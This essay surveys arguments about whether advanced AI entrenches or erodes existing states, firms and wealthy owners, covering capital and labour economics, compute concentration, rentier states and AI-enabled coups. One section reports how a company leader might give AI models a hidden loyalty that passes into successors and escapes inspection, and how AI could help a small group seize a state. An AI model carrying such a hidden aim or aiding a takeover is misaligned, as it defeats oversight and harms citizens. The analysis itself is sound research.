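# Whether advanced AI strengthens or weakens existing states, firms and institutions, and how long they have to act

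## What the question asks and who counts as an established power

Advanced AI means systems that can do most of the mental work people now do, at least as well as a good professional. Writers disagree about how such systems would affect the states, companies and wealthy people who hold power today. Some expect AI to make their power permanent, while others expect it to shift influence elsewhere.

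Advanced AI can affect the influence of a large state, a large software firm and a rich family differently, and each can gain relative to some groups while losing relative to others. The state depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can disobey or go on strike. AI that did their jobs would remove that risk, but the state would probably have to get the AI from a private company. The software firm starts with the advantage of owning data centres and having millions of customers, but those customers may stop buying its products if they can have an AI write software to order. The family lives off shares and property. If wages collapse, it will be far better off than anyone who lives by working, but if the growth goes to companies in which it owns nothing, it will fall behind the people who own them.

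### Influence and shares of influence

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". In this sense, a government shows more power when it closes a factory against the owner's wishes than when it lowers a speed limit that everybody wanted lowered.

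Influence is also always over someone. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a way to track who holds power in AI. They build on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. They describe each such relation by A's bases, which are resources such as money or data that do nothing by themselves, and A's means of using them, such as passing a law. They also consider which of B's actions A can affect, how much A changes the likelihood of each, what A gives up by trying, and what B gives up by complying. Because all of this differs from pair to pair, they think it is futile to look for one number that gives an actor's total power. A "share of influence" therefore makes sense only relative to a particular contest.

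Wealth is one of the bases of power, but having more wealth does not always mean having more influence. Say the family owns $1 billion in a country whose total private wealth is $1 trillion, a share of 0.1%. AI then multiplies the country's wealth by ten and the family's by four. The family can now buy four times as much of anything that factories can make more of. But its share has dropped to 0.04%, and when it competes with other owners for something in fixed supply (a stretch of coast, a controlling stake in a newspaper, a politician's attention), it will lose bids it used to win. Likewise, a state's army can improve every year and still deter a neighbour less because the neighbour's army improved faster.

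An incumbent is a state, firm, institution or group that holds much power or wealth before advanced AI arrives. Entrenchment means that an incumbent's position becomes harder for others to overturn. Erosion means that its share of influence falls, even if its wealth or capability rises in absolute terms. Both can happen at once, as when a family's fortune is secure in an unbreakable trust but grows more slowly than everyone else's wealth.

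Who counts as an incumbent depends on the starting date, so the claim that AI favours incumbents could be false for the period from 2020 to 2026 and true for the six years after it. The AI company Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a newcomer that took business and influence from older companies if the starting date is 2020, but an incumbent if it is the end of 2026. By November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a value of more than a trillion dollars, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

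### Four shifts that people confuse

People who warn that AI will concentrate power can have at least four different things in mind.

Influence can move between states. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If computing power turns into economic and military strength, every other country has reason to worry, whatever happens inside the United States.

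Influence can also move between states and firms. A ministry may become unable to work without a supplier's AI, or a government may force a company to hand its AI over. Kim and colleagues judge that technology companies are currently gaining power relative to governments, universities and the public. They infer this mostly from growing investment, cheaper hardware and the spread of capable models. These trends are evidence about the resources behind power, and Kim and colleagues themselves list reducing power to resources as a common mistake in measuring it.

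Power may also shift from the many to the few, if employees, voters and conscripts lose their bargaining power to whoever directs the AI systems that replace them. The few could be officials, executives or shareholders, so this can happen without changing the balance between governments and companies.

Last, influence can move from people to AI systems, if people hand over decisions that they cannot later take back or if the systems act on aims that nobody intended. Powerful people then lose influence along with everyone else. A president or chief executive would keep the office, but outcomes would no longer depend on what he or she wanted.

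One case can contain two of these shifts in opposite directions. A government might buy an AI system to read its citizens' messages, pick out the organisers of protests and plan their arrest. This work used to take tens of thousands of officers and informers, some of whom leaked or refused, so the system entrenches the government against its citizens. But if the AI runs in a company's data centres, the company can raise the price, restrict the uses or cut off the service. The more the government relies on the system, the more power those threats give the company, so the government's influence relative to the company erodes. Stead and Hobbs describe both how governments can combine AI with an existing security apparatus to repress citizens and how suppliers of indispensable AI can dictate terms and resist regulation. They regard the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as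 an early warning.

The company's control depends on how it releases its models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model themselves. A government with its own copy no longer needs the developer's permission, though it still needs chips. Most developers of leading models prefer to keep control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. For 45 of them, the largest group, developers provided access through an interface to their own servers. Unrestricted open weights were the next most common form of release.

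### When machines replace labour

Much of the argument about the many and the few depends on what happens to wages. To analyse this, economists distinguish capital that complements labour from capital that substitutes for it. They write output as a function of capital and labour, Y = F(K, L), and in a competitive market an hour of work earns roughly what one more hour would add to output. Capital complements labour when more capital raises that amount. For example, a driver with a lorry moves more than a porter with a handcart, and can earn more for it. Capital substitutes for labour when it does the worker's job. If an AI system can do a bookkeeper's work hour for hour, output depends on the sum L + M, where M is hours of machine work, and no employer has a reason to pay a bookkeeper more per hour than the machine costs. If the machine costs two dollars an hour, the wage can't exceed two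 dollars an hour, and this limit falls as computing gets cheaper.

AI is capital, in that somebody pays for it, owns it and uses it to produce things. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, also calls it synthetic labour. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and made mental work more valuable, whereas AI increasingly replaces mental work, does not tire, and costs little to copy once built. Zeytoon-Nejad also expects AI to complement workers who learn to use it well. AI can replace workers in some jobs and complement them in others, or do both in the same job in different years.

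Labour-replacing AI, at the far end of this range, does nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply than people, so human labour loses most of its market value. Income would then go to whoever owns the machines and the other things production still needs, such as land and energy. Workers could also no longer use strikes as an effective threat, so the change would affect politics as well as pay.

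The speed of the change matters separately from its size. Stead and Hobbs distinguish a country or company that builds up its advantage gradually from one that pulls ahead suddenly through an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In the gradual case, rivals and legislatures can see what is coming and react. How far ahead one developer could get, and for how long, is in dispute.

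### What frontier AI needs, and who holds it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers need chips, data centres, energy, skilled staff and money to build and run it, and in late 2026 no single party controls all five.

Control is most concentrated in the chip supply. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and on three makers of specialised memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia, which designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Money alone cannot quickly expand the supply. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast AI compute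 can grow, because new factories take years to build. Governments can also limit who gets the chips, as the United States has done by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

Most AI chips go to a few American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives rather uncertain estimates of how much compute leading AI developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of their compute, largely from these five companies, while Google DeepMind could use its parent company's chips. A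 large software firm that trails in building models can therefore still supply compute to a company that leads.

The largest data centres can now use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026, which Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle, has computing hardware with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Supplying that much electricity again involves public authorities. Quartz (2026) reports that in November 2025 Virginia's utility regulator approved a new class of rates that requires very large customers to pay for at least 85% of the distribution and transmission capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it.

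Skilled staff are harder to own than chips. Companies employ most of the people who matter at the frontier of AI. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from universities working alone. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. Those already there tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. The next generation may be different, since nine of the ten universities best represented among researchers at a leading AI conference in 2025 were Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

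Understanding AI reports that the five big owners of compute spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of the year, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors and Anthropic raised $95 billion. Even Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, so they too need outside capital. A rich family that cannot build a frontier model can therefore buy part of a company that does, provided it picks the right company and the company is selling.

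### Three positions

The first position is that advanced AI will keep today's holders of power and wealth in place. It holds that once labour has lost its value, people without property will have few ways to get ahead, and rulers will no longer need the cooperation of the people they rule. Opponents of this view expect influence to move from its present holders to AI companies, small groups or AI systems, and much of the new wealth to go to newcomers. A third argument is that whoever stands to lose influence has to shape AI while they still have enough influence to do so. This argument most naturally fits the view that established powers will lose influence, but it also applies to citizens who fear that their rulers will become impossible to remove.

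Which of these is right depends a good deal on whether ruling groups and established firms have usually kept their position through past changes in technology. It also depends on whether governments can still make AI companies do what they want, and on how far ahead of its rivals one developer can get and stay.

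## The case that AI fixes today's distribution of wealth in place

The simplest argument for entrenchment rests on compound growth. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from a model he calls naive, in which people use today's resources to make tomorrow's, and whoever controls the inputs controls the output. If every owner earns the same return and reinvests the same fraction of it, all holdings grow at the same rate and nobody's share changes. Someone with 1% of the world's wealth now would have 1% of a far larger total in a thousand years.

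Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. His main explanation is that people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation or decide what it will want. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most output goes to wages. If the capital stock grows by 3% a year and everybody saves the same fraction of their income from work or property, that owner's share of capital halves in about 34 years, because workers save too. Governments also tax fortunes and sometimes seize them, and owners die and leave their money to heirs or managers with other plans. Christiano counts a fortune as lasting only while it serves the same values, so a founder loses influence when a foundation's trustees drift from the founder's cause, even if the foundation keeps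 all its money.

Labour-replacing AI would weaken most of the forces that now redistribute wealth. Someone who owns 1% of all resources would own about 1% of the machines that do the work, and so collect about 1% of the income that used to go to workers. Owners could also build AI managers that share their aims exactly and copy them for as long as they liked. Taxation is a harder problem for this argument. Christiano supposes that machines able to argue as persuasively as people may win political representation. If 1% of those machines shared an owner's values, that owner would not need to fear the vote. This is the weakest step, because governments would have to treat machines as constituents while letting owners decide what those constituents want. Christiano calls the overall result a "crystallization of influence" and considers it plausible but far from certain.

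Even in such a world, shares would stay fixed only if everybody were equally patient. Suppose the yearly return is 30%. One owner starts with 1% of all wealth and reinvests everything, while the others reinvest 80% of their returns, so their wealth grows by 24% a year. The patient owner catches up with all the others combined when 0.01 × 1.30^t = 0.99 × 1.24^t, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.24), or about 97 years. At a 5% return, the same difference in habits would take about 480 years, so fast growth also makes wealth shift to patient owners sooner. This does little for people near the bottom, because even at a 30% return an equally patient owner who starts with a millionth of the world's wealth needs about 292 years, and someone who starts with nothing never catches up.

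### Buying talent

Today people can also get rich without starting rich, by being unusually good at something. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that this route exists because it is surprisingly hard to turn money into first-rate work. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000. SpaceX started two years later and had much less money for most of its history, yet it has achieved far more. A century earlier, the Wright brothers had only the resources of a bicycle shop but flew before the well-funded Samuel Langley could.

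L Rudolf L gives several reasons why money has not bought more talent. Talented people are scarce, people who lack a talent are bad at recognising it in others, and those who have it often care more about their own project than about pay. AI workers that investors can copy would remove these obstacles. Many rich companies now compete for the same star researcher, but if the star were an AI, everyone who could pay for the chips would get a copy, and it would work on whatever the buyer wanted. A venture capital fund that now has to find a human founder could instead pay for hundreds of companies run by AI.

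Newcomers would then lose their routes to the top. L Rudolf L acknowledges that AI tools currently make it easier to start a company, but that advantage lasts only while a human founder still adds something. Science would stop being a route early, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Politics might stay open longest, since voters probably want people to represent them. L Rudolf L doubts that governments would reduce differences in wealth afterwards, because large reductions in the past followed wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues. Whoever had significant capital when labour lost its value would have a permanent advantage. L Rudolf L later added that "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money, and that the main worry is the loss of human agency and of social change, more than the gap between rich and poor.

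Blue Origin and SpaceX illustrate well how scarce talent can matter more than money, but they are weaker evidence about what happens once talent is plentiful. If every investor can hire the same AI, hiring it gives nobody an edge, and success depends on whatever remains scarce, which might be chips, land, customers or government permission. Existing owners have more of some of these than of others.

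In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander restates the argument in a form close to Christiano's. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return and the distribution of wealth doesn't change. But he adds that some people could become enormously richer than others in the years just before this point, for instance if shares in AI companies rise by orders of magnitude. AI would then fix in place the distribution that exists after those years, which may be quite different from today's.

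Alexander also thinks it fairly likely that governments would intervene. Voters who tolerate large fortunes because capitalism produces growth may be less tolerant of immortal, unemployed plutocrats. A tax that keeps the return on large fortunes below the economy's growth rate would shrink them relative to the economy every year. If the economy grows by 30% a year and fortunes grow by 24% after tax, their relative size halves in about 15 years. Alexander also imagines returns so high that people could get rich from a basic income. At a thousandfold return, someone who invests half of a $50,000 payment has $25 million a year later. Billionaires would still be far ahead, but the most noticeable gap might be between people who had been investing for centuries and people born recently.

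In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls lasting oligarchy a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all, but he doesn't calculate how narrow it is. The most likely escape he describes depends on governments that still answer to voters. L Rudolf L expects AI to weaken that accountability, because a state that no longer needs its people's work has less reason to look after them.

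### When capital stops needing workers

Falling returns on capital also limited past fortunes, independently of politics. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong, about the past, to claim that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital, each unit earns less and the workers who use it earn more.

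The strength of this brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. If capital starts with a third of income and capital per worker grows a hundredfold with nothing else changing, capital's share falls to about 0.5% when σ is 0.5 and rises to about 83% when σ is 2.

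Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Inventions that make workers more productive have kept demand for labour and capital growing at roughly the same rate, so capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. AI and robots that can do all the work would push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, above 1, and owners could keep accumulating capital without reducing their returns much.

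Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to show how this would affect incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. It would probably go higher, because the assets most likely to gain are shares in companies. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, while the bottom half hold 1%. Much of poorer families' wealth is in their homes, which are of little use for making chips or robots. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of the level at which the Gini coefficient for income might settle. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

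They expect the gap to keep widening after that. Large investors can buy into private companies that small investors cannot, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New founders now take some wealth from old investors, but this "wealth churn" would stop once investors owned the machines that acted as entrepreneurs. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to people who were rich at the start, saved the most, bound their heirs to do the same, and took enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bankrupt.

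Much the same would apply to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it. If machines can run without workers, that source of growth disappears, and income per person stays roughly proportional to the capital each country began with.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme assumptions. One is that machines can perfectly replace people in everything. Strictly, even this only caps wages at the cost of the machine, and labour's share vanishes as machines become numerous or cheap. The other is that capital grows without limit while workers still earn something. Each additional machine must then earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht points out that rapid progress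 makes this harder, because it makes last year's hardware obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a new machine must always earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return ever falls below that, accumulation stops and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

As long as wages are a noticeable part of income, even 20% or 30%, people without property have a way to acquire some. If capital receives 80% of income and workers save as large a fraction of their income as owners do, an owner's 1% share of the world's capital halves in about 119 years when capital grows by 3% a year, and in about 15 years when it grows by 30%. Workers save less than the rich do, so the real decline would be slower.

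Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work out when labour's share of income would fall to zero. In their model, output requires both physical machines and instructions for running them, which can come from people or AI. If any essential tasks still need a person, human work becomes the scarce input, and labour's share recovers after a period of higher inequality. Capital's share reaches 100% only if AI can do every essential task. The gains then go to the owners of computers and robots, because anyone running AI can copy the software onto more hardware until hardware becomes scarce. For simplicity, Growiec and colleagues also assume that inequality among the owners of each kind of capital stays constant, so the model cannot show whether today's owners will still be the owners in fifty years.

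Economists can also construct cases in which capital's share falls. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) relays a thought experiment in which that share goes to zero, either because production always requires both people and machines or because machines become so abundant that nobody pays for them. But Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that labour's share falls toward zero in every canonical model of automation if automation goes far enough.

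The best reason to doubt those models is that people may want some things to come from other people. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep paying for human art and company because a human provides them. The economist Alex Imas described some evidence for this in a conversation with Patel in June 2026. In an experiment with real payments, people offered much more for an art print by a person than for one by an AI when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. So people will pay extra for a connection with the artist, at least for now, but less when many others can buy the same thing.

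Trammell answered in that conversation that spending will come to reflect the wishes of whoever saves the most. Suppose most rich people eventually have enough machines and spend their money on human dancers and doctors, but a few always want more machines, perhaps to settle other planets. Those few will reinvest more and, like the patient owner in the example above, end up with most of the wealth. Human services could then support many people comfortably and still be a tiny part of the economy. The arithmetic is sound, but the process takes a long time and requires that nobody taxes or breaks up the largest fortunes in the meantime.

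### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel want governments to set a high, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. They admit that with advanced AI the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend on saving. It would also be easier to avoid, because higher returns would let investors shift their capital between countries faster. If an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, it takes a year at most. Land cannot move, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

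Albrecht objects that even a perfectly coordinated tax would hurt workers. If savers want a 4% return after tax and the tax takes half, they will fund only machines that earn at least 8%. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned 5% or 6%, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. The more readily savers respond to returns, the more wages fall, and Trammell and Patel's own forecast relies on capital that multiplies and moves very readily.

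This is a serious problem for the decades in which most people still live on wages. It matters less in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where people without capital have almost no wages to lose and would gain from any share of even a slower-growing economy. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects the two sides also have different goals, since Albrecht looks at how much workers have, while Trammell and Patel look at how far behind they are.

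Governments could also hand out the capital itself. Growiec and colleagues favour either a basic income that rises with capital income or "universal basic capital", a stake in the economy's capital that each person holds and cannot sell. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank such schemes by how much control they give citizens. People who receive a basic income depend on the state to keep paying it, whereas shares would also let them vote on what companies do. A basic income could therefore make everyone comfortable without changing who has influence.

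### Who would own the machines

All of these arguments depend on people owning the machines and on courts upholding their claims. Thompson finds it odd to imagine that people would still control AI with such fantastic abilities under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it or, if they kept control, that abundance would change their ideas about property. L Rudolf L's best case, a richer and more static version of Norway, depends on the law holding for as long as the advantage is supposed to last.

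Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows only if AI replaces essentially all labour, people remain the main owners of capital and invest it sensibly, the law protects fortunes of any size, and governments redistribute little. Zvi grants that the conclusion follows from these conditions by basic mathematics, but doubts several of them. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the wealth of those instructed to maximise returns will outgrow that of human owners through the same compounding that favours patient people. Jan Kulveit, in a comment on the essay, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

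To keep their share of wealth, today's owners must also own the things that grow. Patel asks why the Rockefellers' descendants do not control everything. Heirs and foundations spent much of the old money, and before index funds existed it was very hard to buy a slice of the whole economy. Most of today's value comes from a small part of the economy of a hundred years ago, and families that did not own that part fell behind. Trammell thinks that buying a slice is still fairly easy, since privately held firms account for well under 20% of the total value of American companies, leaving out the smallest, and the leading AI companies will probably list their shares. Beren Millidge argues that existing owners will miss the new kinds of capital that AI creates, in which case an owner's share could shrink even if they reinvested every dollar for a century.

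## The case that AI frees rulers from depending on people

Courts protect a fortune only while rulers want them to. A second argument for entrenchment is that rulers have always needed the support of much of the population, and that AI could end this need.

Dean Ball makes a short version of this case in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), on a blog that OpenAI hosts, though he speaks only for himself. A government needs force, administration and money, and so far people have supplied all three. Soldiers and clerks can refuse to cooperate, and taxpayers can hide their income or stop working, so rulers bargain with them by offering pay, rights, schools or votes. Ball thinks that autonomous machines could soon do the work of soldiers and police, that AI could run most of the bureaucracy, and that data centres could bring in the revenue that now comes from people's work. A government with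 all of this would no longer need to bargain with the population, because people would have little left to withhold.

Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". In the same 1741 essay, Hume wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects like animals but still had to win over his guards. So even the harshest ruler needed the willing support of at least a few people. AI guards could bring that number close to zero.

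The argument holds only if AI can replace nearly everyone rulers depend on. If a president automates the ministries but still relies on human soldiers, the clerks lose their leverage and the soldiers gain more, because the soldiers are now the ones whose refusal could bring the government down. Robotics is less advanced than office software, so rulers could go on depending on soldiers for some time after they automate the ministries.

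### Revenue without taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) covers the financial side in more detail. Laine also wrote the essay about capital, under the name L Rudolf L, so the two sources are not independent. Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting.

Schooling illustrates the first reason. Suppose a government spends $100,000 educating a child, and this raises the adult's earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a 30% tax rate the treasury gets back $240,000, leaving out interest. If labour-replacing AI makes the adult's work worthless, the treasury gets back nothing, and a government interested only in revenue would rather put the $100,000 into a data centre. Parents may still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine point out that nobody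 with money would have a financial reason to fund the school. They add that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states that didn't.

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on income from a natural resource such as oil. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its government revenue from corporate taxes. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether ordinary rich countries come to rely on AI companies for a share of revenue similar to what oil states get from oil.

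Oil money doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries started out desperately poor, spent decades under a single autocrat and earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

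The sultan's case partly supports Drago and Laine, although it looks like a counterexample. If he built clinics because he feared a revolt, AI that can spot plotters early and drones that can defeat an uprising would remove his reason to build them. A ruler who has bought people off can also go back to repressing them once the danger has passed.

Norway is a better reason for hope. It was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, suggested another explanation in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She said Norway may be safe because oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, compared with roughly 70%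 in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

The share of revenue a state gets from one industry doesn't fully explain how its people fare. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, about the same share as Norway gets from oil, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Institutions evidently matter a lot. Still, no established democracy among these cases took 90% of its revenue from one industry, and AI could put many democracies in that position.

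Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI does not run out, so rulers would have no reason to prepare to do without it. Oil states also still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. But a government that relies on taxes from a few AI companies has to keep those companies cooperative, which it would not have to do with an oil field.

People who lose leverage over their rulers would not necessarily become poor. Hadshar expects rich countries to redistribute some of the gains at home, though she doubts they would be generous to poor countries. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* raises the possibility that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. But a bad ruler would also be very hard to remove. Even a dictator's death might not end the regime, because AI could go on governing by the dead dictator's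 wishes.

### Seizing the state from inside

AI could also help someone else replace the present rulers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group might do this, focusing mainly on heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies.

A head of state might order that the AI systems in the army and the ministries obey him or her personally instead of the law. If the head of state later cancelled an election, there would be fewer soldiers who could refuse orders and fewer civil servants who could resign or tell a newspaper. The leader of an AI company might instead give its models a secret loyalty, a hidden aim of serving one person, which the models could build into their successors. If the government bought those models, the company's leader could gain control of parts of the state. The company's staff might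 have noticed or objected if AI had not taken over their work. Outside inspectors might also miss the hidden aim if the only AI capable of finding it came from the same company.

The third danger is that a few people could have far better AI than anyone else. Large projects have always needed many helpers, and the organisers had to persuade them that the project was at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group that could do as much with AI would not have to persuade anyone else.

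A coup replaces the people who control a state but leaves its institutions in place. The army and the ministries carry on under new leaders, possibly stronger than before. So AI could entrench a state while helping someone overthrow its government. If a president uses AI to stay in office illegally, both the state and the president become harder to challenge, and voters and the legislature lose power.

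80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, which is some reason to think an AI-enabled coup is unlikely there. But plotters in those countries have needed many people to go along with them, and the argument is that AI will soon remove that need. Another reason for doubt is that armies are slow to buy new technology. Hadshar answers that competition can speed them up, as it did when the United States built the atomic bomb in four or five years, and that an army that has hardly begun to vet AI may be careless if it suddenly has to hurry.

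She also thinks a coup would not require a fully automated army. A battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed the coup had already succeeded, and AI might help plotters create that impression. If so, human soldiers offer less protection than they seem to while an army is only partly automated. Drago and Laine are unsure whether automating an army makes a coup easier or harder overall. Fewer people have to agree before an automated army acts, but its builders can use software to limit who may command it. Anyone planning a coup would also have to trust the AI not to turn on them.

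### Facial recognition and protest in China

Economists have tested one part of the argument, that AI makes protest less of a threat. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which the police or other public security bodies bought from makers of facial recognition AI.

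Police bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also used only the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This gave estimates of 0.35 to 0.38, but the method splits the data at random, and the middle estimate across 100 random splits was 0.24.

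Finding out whether the AI reduced unrest was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest, then tested whether the same predicted unrest led to less actual unrest where police already had more AI. With an average stock of AI, an increase of one standard deviation in predicted unrest raised actual unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, it raised actual unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. The difference of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.12, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

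A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather on protests by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had bought. The result for AI outside public security counts against the idea that places with modern, well-run governments simply have fewer protests.

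Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Spending on repression also helped pay for better AI. Two years after its first contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, an AI supplier had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers.

Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. The technology they studied helps officers find people, but officers still have to make the arrests and could refuse. The fall in hiring fits the argument that rulers will need fewer people, although they didn't examine whether the remaining officers had less influence over their superiors. The results matter most for the comparison with Oman. If even the AI of the 2010s reduced the unrest that a given grievance caused, it gave autocrats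 less to fear. The study doesn't show whether Chinese officials then spent less on keeping citizens content. More capable AI might suppress protest more effectively, but it might also help protesters organise, and a study of police purchases can't show which effect would be larger.

### Elections, courts and rival elites

One reply is that democracies do not give people rights in exchange for their work. Pensioners and the unemployed vote, and governments look after them. Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised this point and doubted that Americans would ever let anyone take away rights that earlier generations had fought for.

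Hadshar agreed that the United States would probably not abolish the vote, but she fears elections that decide very little, which is close to what others call gradual disempowerment. In her example, party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI that favours the companies supplying it. The candidates compete over who will pay the largest benefits, and voters are satisfied because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what people see in the news.

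Pensioners get money from the government without working, but they live among workers who have parents to support, expect to retire themselves, and could strike if the government stopped paying pensions. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people in a country where almost no one could strike. Elections may also come too rarely to matter if AI changes the economy several times between them.

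A judge can declare a president's order illegal, but the ruling works only if the officials and soldiers carrying out the order stop. If AI systems take over their jobs, those systems will have to obey the court rather than the president for the ruling to work. Ball makes a similar point with James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers", limits on power that exist only on paper. Legislators can still decide whom government AI must obey. They will find this easier while the government depends on people, which is one reason to act early.

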